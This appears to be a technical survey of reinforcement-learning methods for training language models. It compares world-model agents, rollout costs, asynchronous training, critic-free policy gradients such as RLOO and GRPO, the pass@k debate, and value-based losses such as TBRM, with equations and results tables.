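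EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) plans with a learned model that predicts the next state and reward in a compact internal representation. Before each move, the agent samples several candidate actions, simulates their consequences and gives more simulations to the promising ones. The policy then learns to imitate the result of this search. The agent was tested on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its median score was 1.29 and its mean, pulled up by a few very high scores, was 2.43. It beat the human on 15 games, but on Private Eye it scored 100 points against the human's 70,000.

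Such results are not due to the learned model alone. BBF, which learns Q-values and uses no model to plan or to generate training experience, averaged 2.25 on the same benchmark, twice DreamerV3's 1.12. On 20 simulated control tasks with low-dimensional inputs, EfficientZero V2 and another planning agent, TD-MPC2, averaged 723 and 741 points against 552 for the model-free method SAC, but DreamerV3 averaged only 517. EfficientZero V2's lead also narrowed as the agents received more real experience. A learned model therefore seems most valuable when data is scarce, and even then careful reuse of old experience can achieve much of the gain.

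Learning a world model saves data but requires more computation. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives training times per Atari 100k game, on a single consumer GPU, of 4 to 4.5 hours for DreamerV3 and 145 to 150 hours for DIAMOND, whose world model generates each frame by diffusion. An Atari emulator can run through the benchmark's two hours of play in minutes. The benchmark limits real play artificially, as a stand-in for settings such as robotics where the limit is real. Someone who only wanted a good Atari player could run the emulator for longer.

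Dreamer 4's simulator generates 21 frames per second on one H100, a data-centre GPU, while Minecraft runs at 20 on a home computer. Running many simulations together on the GPU would reduce the GPU time each one needs, but the real game still takes little computing power. Dreamer 4 does avoid having to let a half-trained agent act in the real game.

### An environment that is already exact

Hafner and colleagues write that a half-trained robot often can't learn by acting in the real world because it is hard to keep the robot safe, reset the scene and provide rewards in real time. None of these difficulties arises with a mathematics problem. A wrong answer does no damage, the trainer resets the task by submitting the prompt again, and a program takes milliseconds to compare the answer with the correct one and give the reward. Code needs a sandbox, an isolated computer on which programs can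 do no harm, but the trainer can reset it by restoring a saved copy.

A learned simulator would also have to be very accurate to compete. Suppose a program earns a reward of 1 only if it passes all 200 tests. A simulator that predicts each test correctly 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, predicts the whole set correctly only 37% of the time. Running the tests gives the right answer except for the occasional flaky test. Tree search can also plan using the exact rules, without learning any dynamics.

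Samuel Knoche's 2026 post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, part of a LessWrong exchange on this point, asked why neural networks seem to need so much more data than people do. Knoche attributed much of the difference to unfair comparisons, such as comparing a teenager who has years of experience of the world with a network that starts from nothing. Knoche attributed another part to the lack of model-based reinforcement learning in language models, and called RLHF and verifiable-reward training "model-free" because they learn from real trajectories and have no learned model in which to plan or imagine.

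One commenter objected to calling verifiable-reward training "model-free" because the training environment is itself a model. The commenter also objected to the label for RLHF, which uses a learned reward model. The commenter argued that running the environment is more accurate than imagining it and often takes less compute, since a giant neural network would be replacing a few shell scripts and file operations. The commenter acknowledged that some environments are slow, such as a large gradient-descent run.

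The dispute is partly about words. If "model-based" requires a *learned* model, as it does in this report, training against a real test suite is model-free. The commenter's substantive claim is that developers lose little by doing without a learned model. Knoche had conceded much of this in the post, writing that AI laboratories have concentrated on areas where direct computation takes fewer resources than a learned world model. Knoche expects model-based methods to matter where rewards are hard to check, interaction is expensive, or an agent must keep learning after deployment. In a later comment, Knoche gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with some further training techniques, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving.

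That concession also limits the argument from exact environments. Developers chose mathematics and programming partly because these tasks are easy to run and check. This explains what laboratories have done so far, but other work they might want language models to learn may not be as easy to run and check.

### Why rollouts are expensive

Even with an exact, resettable environment, rollouts take up most of the training time. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, a report on the training system ROLL Flash, put their share at over 70%. Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ReFlow*, give about 80%, and Sheng, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Laminar*, give up to 83.1% for reasoning tasks. The figures in *Part II* and *ReFlow* come from earlier papers, and *Laminar* and *ReFlow* share an author, so these are not three independent measurements. In all three, though, producing the answers takes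 several times as long as learning from them.

The main reason is that a language model writes its tokens one after another. For each token, the GPU must read the model's weights from memory, and this takes nearly as long for 8 answers in parallel as for 64. Generation is therefore efficient only while many answers are in progress. Extra GPUs let the trainer generate more answers at once but do little to speed up any single answer.

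Uneven answer lengths make this worse. Sheng and colleagues found that in some tasks the 99th-percentile length is ten times the median, and Lu and colleagues cite cases where the longest answers exceed twenty times the median. Suppose the median answer in a batch has 5,000 tokens, the longest has 100,000, and each answer grows by 50 tokens per second. Half the answers finish within 100 seconds, but the batch takes 2,000 seconds. For most of that time the GPUs are working on only a few answers. Tian and colleagues measured idle times of up to 60% of a training step when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs.

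Tools add delays of their own. A request to a code sandbox may have to queue, and a test suite may take seconds or minutes. According to Tian and colleagues, running tools can take up most of the time in agent tasks, so the length of an answer is no longer a good guide to how long it will take.

### Asynchronous training and stale answers

The usual remedy is asynchronous training, which runs generation and training at the same time, whereas synchronous training makes each wait for the other. An answer's staleness is the number of updates between the policy version that generated it and the current one.

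Lu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the time per training step that shows what this gains. Let N be the number of answers in a batch, K the number of GPU workers, μ_gen and μ_train the average times to generate an answer and to train on it once, and L the longest generation time. If α is the permitted staleness and the trainer divides the workers optimally between the two jobs, then

$$T_{\text{sync}} \le \frac{N}{K}(\mu_{\text{gen}}+\mu_{\text{train}}) + L, \qquad T_{\text{async}} \le \frac{N}{K}(\mu_{\text{gen}}+\mu_{\text{train}}) + \frac{L}{\alpha+1}.$$

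Allowing more staleness shortens the wait for the slowest answer without changing the amount of work. With 512 answers, 64 workers, averages of 150 and 25 seconds, and a longest answer of 2,000 seconds, the synchronous limit is 3,400 seconds. It falls to 2,400 with a staleness of one update, 1,900 with three and 1,650 with seven, so most of the gain comes from the first few updates of staleness.

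ROLL Flash ran up to 2.24 times as fast as synchronous training on verifiable-reward tasks. It was 2.72 times as fast on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and 1.81 times as fast on software engineering.

Systems differ in how they deliver new weights to the generators. In PipelineRL, as SemiAnalysis explains, the trainer sends new weights while answers are still in progress, so different versions of the policy may write different parts of one answer. Sheng and colleagues found that mixing versions can slow learning, and that interrupted answers require extra computation because the generator has to reprocess their existing text. Their system, Laminar, lets each generator finish its answers with one version and collect new weights when it is ready. It also moves the last few long answers onto a small number of machines so that the others can start new ones. On clusters of up to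 1,024 GPUs, Laminar processed data up to 5.48 times as fast as the systems they compared it with.

An exact correction for answers sampled from an older policy would weight each answer by the product of its tokens' probability ratios, new policy over old. If every token in a 10,000-token answer is 0.1% more likely under the new policy, the weight is about 22,000, and if every token is 0.1% less likely, it is about 0.00005. A few answers with large weights would then determine almost all of the update.

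Truncated importance sampling caps w at a fixed limit, much as CISPO caps the ratio for each token. TOPR, another method that ROLL Flash supports, truncates the weight only for unsuccessful rollouts. As the policy moves away from an unsuccessful rollout, w falls towards zero and the rollout stops affecting the update. Successful rollouts get a weight of 1, so they keep their full influence even if the current policy has become unlikely to produce them.

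With such corrections, Lu and colleagues matched the final performance of synchronous training, and allowing a little staleness was often enough to get nearly all of the speed-up. In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, *ReFlow* found that too much staleness made each answer less useful and could destabilise training.

Tian and colleagues also tried reusing recent rollouts, a technique called experience replay that is standard in value-based deep reinforcement learning. Reusing a fixed fraction of the previous step's answers slowed learning and gave a worse final model. A more selective mixture of fresh, stale and replayed answers raised training throughput by up to 2.06 times, with comparable or better results. Sample efficiency matters even for text because rollouts take so much compute, but Tian and colleagues pursued it by reusing old rollouts, without using a model of the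 environment.

### When a simulator would pay for itself

Rollouts take a lot of compute, but a learned simulator would save little of it in single-turn tasks. Most of the compute goes to generating the policy's own text, and the policy would have to write just as much inside a simulated environment. In Dreamer 4, by contrast, the policy is a small network attached to the world model, so choosing an action adds little to the compute needed to generate the next frame.

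Each rollout uses compute for generation, G, and for the environment, E. A simulator that replaces the environment and uses S per rollout changes the total from G + E to G + S. Even if S is zero, the simulator can save at most the fraction E/(G + E).

The length of an answer largely determines G. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, the harder tasks researchers discuss for the next generation would need 1 million to 100 million tokens per answer, 100 to 1,000 times as many as mathematics and code problems. The table below compares three invented but plausible tasks. It assumes that a GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second across all the answers it is generating, and that an ordinary processor core costs a fiftieth as much per second as a GPU.

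| | Mathematics problem | Software repair | Machine-learning research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens the policy writes | 20,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Generation, G | 10 GPU-seconds | 25 GPU-seconds | 500 GPU-seconds |
| Environment | Answer check, 0.01 seconds on one core | 30 commands, 2 minutes on one core | 5 training runs, 4 hours each on one GPU |
| Environment cost, E, in GPU-seconds | 0.0002 | 2.4 | 72,000 |
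| Most that a simulator could save | 0.002% | 9% | 99.3% |
| Tokens a simulator could write for the price of E | 0.4 | 4,800 | 144 million |

To save anything on the mathematics problem, a simulator would have to use less than half a token. For software repair, it could use about 160 tokens per command, but even a simulator that used none would save at most 9%. For machine-learning research, the number of tokens it could use is practically unlimited. If it wrote 10,000 tokens to predict the result of each training run, it would add 25 GPU-seconds to the 500 for generation, and the rollout would take 1/138 as much GPU time as a real one.

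Simulated rollouts may also teach the policy less than real ones. If each is worth a fraction q of a real rollout, the simulator breaks even when

$$q = \frac{G+S}{G+E}.$$

A software simulator that wrote 100 tokens per command would need a q of about 97%, while the machine-learning simulator would need only 0.7%. But q can be negative if the policy learns to exploit a consistent error in the simulator, because more practice then makes it worse at the real task.

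Building the simulator also takes compute. If it needs the results of 10,000 real training runs as data, collecting them takes 40,000 GPU-hours. Each simulated rollout saves about 20 GPU-hours, so about 2,000 rollouts make up for the compute spent on the data. With real four-hour runs, a single training step as large as MiMo-V2.6's, about 25,000 rollouts, would take about 500,000 GPU-hours.

The saving in elapsed time is smaller. At 50 tokens per second, the policy needs 5.6 hours to write a million tokens, so a rollout with five real runs in sequence takes about 26 hours and one with simulated runs takes about 6. The difference still affects staleness. If the trainer updates the policy every hour, the rollout with real runs comes from a policy about 26 versions old by the time it arrives.

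In software repair, tests can add a long wait but little cost. Two minutes of tests may noticeably delay a rollout, but the GPU can work on other answers in the meantime. Better scheduling may therefore recover much of the lost time without a simulator.

These estimates depend on how many tokens the policy generates. If the machine-learning task took 100 million tokens, the top of the range in the Interconnects article, generation would take 50,000 GPU-seconds, and a simulator that used no compute could save only 59% of the total GPU time. Longer tasks do not necessarily favour learned simulators, because the compute needed for the policy's reasoning may grow as fast as the compute needed for the experiments.

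The calculation also assumes that the simulator replaces the environment one action at a time. The LessWrong commenter also suggested temporal abstraction, in which a model predicts the outcome of a whole course of action without predicting each step. A model that could judge a proof strategy before the policy wrote out the proof would reduce G as well as E, and might speed up training even where E is already close to zero. The commenter knew of few systems that come close to doing this. For text, such a model would also do much the same job as a critic.

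## The view that pretraining makes simple gradient estimates sufficient

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that a pretrained model is such a strong starting point that most of PPO's protections against noise are unnecessary. Restarts take little compute, so a trainer can collect many rollouts, but the gradient computed from them still has to point in a useful direction. This looks unlikely for text, because the model chooses among about 100,000 tokens at each of thousands of steps and gets a single score at the end. Early attempts to train text generators with REINFORCE often failed, and researchers blamed noisy gradients and the huge number of possible actions. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that those attempts began with random or weakly trained networks.

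### A few plausible tokens

Ahmadian and colleagues measured how a Llama model fine-tuned on dialogue distributed probability over its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After the first token of an answer, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step, and the top 16 together had more than 90%, so in practice the policy was choosing among a small number of tokens.

This concentration makes the gradient somewhat less noisy. The gradient of log π with respect to the model's token scores has an average squared length of 1 − Σp², where p is each token's probability and the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is almost 1 for a policy that picks tokens uniformly, and at most 0.64 for one that gives its top token 60% probability.

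Pretraining has a far larger effect on how often the policy earns a reward than on gradient noise. Suppose only one particular ten-token answer is correct. A policy that picks uniformly from 32,000 tokens produces it about once in 10^45 attempts, while a policy that gives each correct token a probability of 60% produces it about once in 165. The uniform policy would effectively never earn a reward, so no baseline or critic could help it. Pretraining may therefore matter more for making some rollouts succeed than for reducing noise.

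### REINFORCE, RLOO and PPO compared

*Back to Basics* used two preference datasets, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). The base models were Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B. For each combination of base model and dataset, every method in the table below used the same reward model for training. GPT-4 then judged each trained model's answers to 1,000 test prompts against reference answers from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

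| Method | Baseline | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic, with bootstrapping | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Critic, without bootstrapping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Moving average of past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | The other answer's reward | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | Mean reward of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

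The vanilla policy gradient is PPO with λ = 1 and no probability ratio or clipping. It still trains a critic, but uses it only as a baseline. The method's lead over PPO is therefore evidence against bootstrapping and clipping rather than against critics in general. But the critic's separate estimate for every token did no better than REINFORCE's moving-average baseline.

Two further tests on PPO support this interpretation. Training reward rose with each increase in λ, from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and 1, so relying more on the critic's predictions made the result worse. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved performance. These runs took only two gradient steps per batch, so the policy never moved far from the one that generated the answers.

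The size of PPO's deficit is less certain. On the Llama dialogues, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens and RLOO's about 60, which suggests that PPO training had converged on a poor, terse style. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO but only two for PPO. RLOO's lead over REINFORCE may partly reflect its extra samples per prompt. The answers were also short, and a critic may be more useful over longer horizons.

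### One reward for the whole answer

RLOO gives every token in an answer the same weight, even though some tokens surely contributed more than others. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, prove that this does not bias the gradient. They assume that each token has a true but unknown reward, and that the score for the answer is the sum of these rewards (the theorem also allows discounting). At token t the sum splits into two parts:

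$$R = \underbrace{r_1 + \dots + r_{t-1}}_{\text{fixed before token } t} + \underbrace{r_t + \dots + r_T}_{\text{still open}}.$$

The exact policy gradient weights token t by the expected reward from that token onward. The total reward R also includes rewards from earlier tokens, but these depend only on text the policy has already written, so they act like a baseline and add zero to the expected gradient. The trainer can therefore use R without knowing any individual token's reward. The same argument is usually used to justify dropping past rewards from the gradient.

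The theorem requires samples from the current policy and a score that equals the sum of the token rewards. It also does not account for noise. If one wrong step ruins a 1,000-token proof, the update makes all 1,000 tokens less likely, and only many other rollouts can show that most of them were harmless. He et al. acknowledge this problem. A group's mean reward estimates the policy's expected reward at the start of an answer, but halfway through, the expected reward may be much higher or lower. They therefore expect PPO to outperform RLOO and GRPO if its critic is well initialised. They also propose TRePO, which estimates the value of a partial answer by sampling several continuations, but they did not test it.

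They also treat dividing by the standard deviation as little more than a change of learning rate. That is true when a whole batch shares one divisor, but Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting experiment showed that it is not always true for GRPO, which uses a separate divisor for each group.

### Which parts of GRPO are needed

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed parts of GRPO one at a time. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, sampling eight answers per problem. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format earned 0.1. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's test questions.

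| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5 | 61.1 | 37.9 |
| GRPO | 50.9 | 71.0 | 43.0 |
| GRPO without ratios or clipping | 53.1 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| GRPO with positive advantages only | 35.6 | 70.6 | 41.3 |
| REINFORCE on raw rewards | 44.7 | 63.6 | 41.1 |

Across nine benchmarks and three models, the version without ratios or clipping beat full GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons, lost nine and tied one. Negative feedback mattered much more than ratios or clipping. When training excluded answers with below-average rewards, the smallest model's outputs shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps.

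Removing the group baseline also harmed training. Without it, a wrong answer in the right format has a weight of +0.1, so the update makes that answer more likely. Carrino and colleagues report that training on raw rewards collapsed even for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, although its final GSM8K score was slightly above its starting point. A pretrained policy therefore doesn't make every crude estimate good enough. The REINFORCE runs in *Back to Basics* also used a baseline.

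Neither study shows that large training systems, which have to use stale samples, can do without ratios. The models tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote at most 512 tokens per answer.

### GRPO without a pretrained policy

If pretraining is what makes the critic dispensable, GRPO should struggle when the policy starts from random weights. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) found that it usually does in classical control. The study compared PPO with GRPO and several simpler critic-free baselines on five simulated tasks, with a million environment steps per run and ten runs per setting. PPO with its critic clearly won on Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm), Mountain Car (rocking a car up a hill), and the running tasks HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The critic-free methods performed about equally, so GRPO's group statistics were no better than a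 simple average.

The exception was CartPole, a short task in which a cart balances a pole. The critic-free methods often did better there than PPO, which tended to reach the maximum score and then get worse. De Oliveira and colleagues had not tuned PPO for the task and suspect that it trained too long on each batch.

HalfCheetah was the worst case. No critic-free method learned it without discounting, and GRPO did best with γ = 0.9. In the other tasks an episode can end early, which separates good attempts from bad ones. A HalfCheetah episode always runs to its full length, and its total reward is a poor indicator of whether any particular movement was good.

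These results show that GRPO is not a general replacement for PPO, but they don't isolate the effect of pretraining. Language training usually has one reward at the end, a clear stopping point and several answers to the same prompt. The control experiments had to group episodes with different random starting states, which is probably why small groups worked better than large ones. PPO also updated after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel environments, while GRPO waited for complete episodes. On HalfCheetah, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, this means PPO gets nearly 1,000 rounds of updates and GRPO gets 125.

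*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence from experiments that altered the base model's distribution. The more likely the base model was to sample a response, the more easily reinforcement learning could teach that response.

### The objection that training only sharpens the base model

If the policy learns only from answers it already tends to write, it may never learn to write anything else. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To reduce noise, they drew n answers per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged

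$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. This is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one.

A model can score higher than another on pass@1 but lower on pass@256. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. On pass@1, the trained model scores 60% and the base model 2%. On pass@256, the trained model still scores 60%, but the base model scores about 99%.

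Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

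Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results were similar for code, where guessing is much harder because programs have to pass a set of tests.

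They call the pretrained prior a double-edged sword. It concentrates probability on a small part of the enormous space of possible texts, which makes rewards reachable and simple gradients workable. But it also restricts exploration, because answers far from what the model already writes are mostly nonsense and get no reward, so training steers the model back towards familiar ones.

Another obstacle is that GRPO cannot learn from groups in which every answer fails. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a success. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

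### Replies and later evidence

Results from some small later tests are consistent with those of Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. This is weak evidence of a limit, because the base model already solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts. The same paper found that 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the grader ignored formatting. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a trained Qwen3-14B gained 2.1 points on pass@1 but solved fewer problems than its base model at pass@64. That test had only 30 problems, so a single problem changes pass@64 by 3.3 points.

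Other researchers dispute what a falling pass@k means. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a growing number of others became unsolvable, which hid the gain in the total. Training only on the hardest problems, those with no success in eight rollouts, raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. A fall in the total alone can't rule out new abilities, though Yue and colleagues had also compared the sets of solved problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems where the base model sometimes finds the correct answer but more often gives a particular wrong one.

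Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, deliberately extended the range of problems a model could solve. They took 256 samples per problem to find problems at or just beyond the model's limit, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran ordinary GRPO. They did this three times. Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while GRPO without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. The method is not pure reinforcement learning, because it uses a teacher's solutions, but the GRPO update rule was the same in both cases.

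By late 2026 the dispute had largely shifted to the conditions under which reinforcement learning can improve a model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* finds that training can teach behaviours the base model almost never shows if the reward is correct and dense enough to credit partial progress. In the synthetic tasks of *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning improved only models that already reached some complete solutions. Knowing every component skill was not enough, but reinforcement learning produced large gains once supervised examples had taught a model to combine the skills.

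*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) proposes estimating, before training, how many groups are likely to contain a success that uses the new behaviour. When this number was below a threshold, GRPO strengthened the model's existing habit, but above it the model adopted the new behaviour and applied it across different rules, because successes under any rule trained the same mechanism. The experiments used one small artificial world, and a formula fitted to them did not extend to new model sizes.

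### What the dispute implies for the choice of algorithm

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on the same 2,000 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. The table gives results on 821 held-out problems from the same source.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 28.0 | 69.7 |
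| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 |

PPO, the only one of the six methods with a critic, ranked in the middle on pass@1 and tied with RLOO on pass@256. This supports the claim that simple gradient estimates are sufficient for a pretrained model of this size. It doesn't show that policy gradients are better than value-based methods, because all six are policy-gradient methods.

The limit on exploration isn't a reason to use a critic either. If every rollout earns zero reward, an accurate critic predicts zero everywhere and PPO has nothing to learn from. With a strong KL penalty, the limit comes from the objective. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that such training mainly reweights what the reference model already does. That would be true of any algorithm that maximised the same objective.

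A better algorithm could still improve results a great deal on problems the base model already solves occasionally. After training, every method's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A method that learned more from each rare success could make the model solve many of these problems reliably.

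## The view that value learning and search are underused

Some researchers think that language-model training gets too little from each rollout. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* that policy-gradient methods usually need fresh rollouts, depend on extra components such as critics and clipping, and divide credit among tokens crudely. A related complaint is that PPO, RLOO and GRPO never look ahead before choosing a token, even though the transition rule for text is as exact as the rules of chess.

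### What value learning could add

A Q-learning update needs only a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Any policy can have chosen the action, so a trainer can reuse old rollouts many times. Seohong Park's 2025 essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* gives the example of a robot dog that learned to walk from scratch in 20 minutes in the real world.

Q-learning can also join good parts of different rollouts. Suppose one rollout shows a robot moving from a door to a table, and another shows it moving from the table to a window. Neither shows the whole route, but the second gives the table a high value, and that value becomes the target for the last step of the first. Q-values also assign credit step by step, because the value falls at the step where a mistake happens.

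Joining rollouts is harder for text because the state is everything written so far. Once two answers differ by a token, they can never reach the same state again. A network may treat similar texts alike, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Researchers have tried several ways to use Q-values with language models. ILQL uses a cautious update to avoid overrating tokens missing from its stored data. Yang and colleagues describe Q-SFT as a modified form of supervised fine-tuning that performs Q-learning by encoding Q-values in the model's token probabilities. Q♯ keeps the policy frozen and adds learned Q-values to the policy's token scores during generation. ArCHer, a 2024 method for multi-turn tasks, learns the value of whole messages from old and new rollouts, then uses a policy gradient to train the model's token choices within each message.

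### Errors that accumulate over a long answer

The Bellman equation relates the value of an action to the values of the actions that can follow it. For text with a single reward at the end and no discounting, it is

$$Q^*(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } a \text{ ends the answer } y,\\ \max_b Q^*(s\,|\,a,\;b) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here s | a is the text s with token a appended. The value of a token equals the value of the best token that can follow it. Q-learning uses its own estimates of the values on the right-hand side, because it doesn't have the true ones.

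The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose 100,000 possible tokens all have the same true value, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest estimate will be about 0.044 too high on average. That excess enters the target for the previous token, where another maximum adds to it. After 100 tokens the total could reach 4.4, although the reward is never more than 1. With only 16 plausible tokens at each step, it could still reach 1.8. Real errors are correlated and real tokens differ in value, so the bias would normally be smaller. A trainer can also cap the estimates at 1, but good and bad tokens that both reach the cap then have the same estimate.

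Park, who works mainly on methods that reuse old data, thinks this accumulation is the main reason Q-learning does not yet scale to tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Next-token prediction doesn't have this problem, because its target is the actual next token. Discounting limits the total error. If every target is off by ε, the total is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε for γ = 0.99 and 1,000ε for γ = 0.999. Park suspects this is why practitioners rarely set γ above 0.999. In language-model training, γ is normally 1, so the error can grow with every token.

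Park and colleagues tested four standard algorithms on simulated robot tasks that took more than 1,000 steps. The training data covered the tasks well and contained up to a billion recorded steps, 1,000 times as many as usual. None of the algorithms solved all the tasks, and performance often levelled off far below the optimum. Larger models and longer training didn't fix this. Accumulated bias can't explain every failure, because one of the four algorithms only imitates the recordings and another learns from complete outcomes without bootstrapping.

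The better evidence is that shortening the chain of estimates was the only change that substantially helped. One way to do this is to add up the actual rewards for n steps before using an estimate. With n = 100, the chain for a 10,000-token answer would have 100 links instead of 10,000. In ArCHer, the message-level chain for a 30-message episode has only 30 links. Raising λ towards 1 has a similar effect in PPO, and Ahmadian and colleagues found that it improved training. Park points out that most such techniques reduce the problem by a constant factor and don't remove it.

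### Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization

Yuan and colleagues keep the Bellman equation but avoid passing estimates from token to token. Their method, TBRM, starts from the objective with a KL penalty. The penalty replaces the maximum with a smoother function, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. With rewards measured in units of β, the "soft" Bellman equation is

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{\beta} + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_b \exp Q(s,b),$$

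where s′ is the next state and V is zero once the answer has ended. The optimal policy chooses token a with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

A language model already calculates its probabilities this way. Its last layer produces a score for every token, called a logit, and a token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. TBRM therefore treats the logits as Q-values and uses no additional network.

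*LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and argues that ordinary pretraining already makes the logits soft Q-values. This is less useful than it sounds, because any set of logits satisfies the soft Bellman equation for some reward, which can be found by solving the equation for r. Pretraining gives the model logits that fit a reward under which the training text is good behaviour, but that reward may not match a verifier's.

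During training, the two sides of the equation differ by an amount called the Bellman residual. The classical method squares the residual at every token and minimises the sum, but this works poorly when nearly every token has a reward of zero. TBRM adds up the residuals over the whole answer and squares the total. Because Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a | s), every V between the first token and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The loss for one answer is then

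$$L(\theta) = \Big(V_\theta(x) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)^2.$$

In the earlier example, the reference model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and β = 0.5, so r/β is 2 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loss is zero for every answer when V is 0.49 and the policy makes each correct answer 4.5 times as likely as the reference model does (a log-ratio of 1.51) and each wrong answer 0.61 times as likely (a log-ratio of −0.49). The policy then solves the problem in 45% of attempts, which is the optimum given earlier. Before training, all the log-ratios are zero. If V is already 0.49, the total residual is −1.51 for a correct answer and +0.49 for a wrong one, so gradient descent makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong one less likely.

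V comes from the model's own logits, so TBRM can learn from one answer per prompt. It also needs no critic, probability ratio or clipping.

Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 mathematics problems for 760 steps, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives the average accuracy over their six benchmarks.

| Method | Answers per prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
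|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

With the same number of answers, TBRM beat PPO and GRPO by about one point. On the 7B model with one answer per prompt, it used a third less GPU memory than PPO and 22.5% less time per step. It was also about three times as fast per step as GRPO, which had to generate four times as many answers.

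A one-point lead is small compared with the 9 to 20 points that all the methods gained. The methods also differed in more than the loss, since TBRM's learning rate was 2 to 2.5 times the one PPO used for its policy. The results still show that a simple value-based loss can train a language model about as well as the standard methods, at least on short answers.

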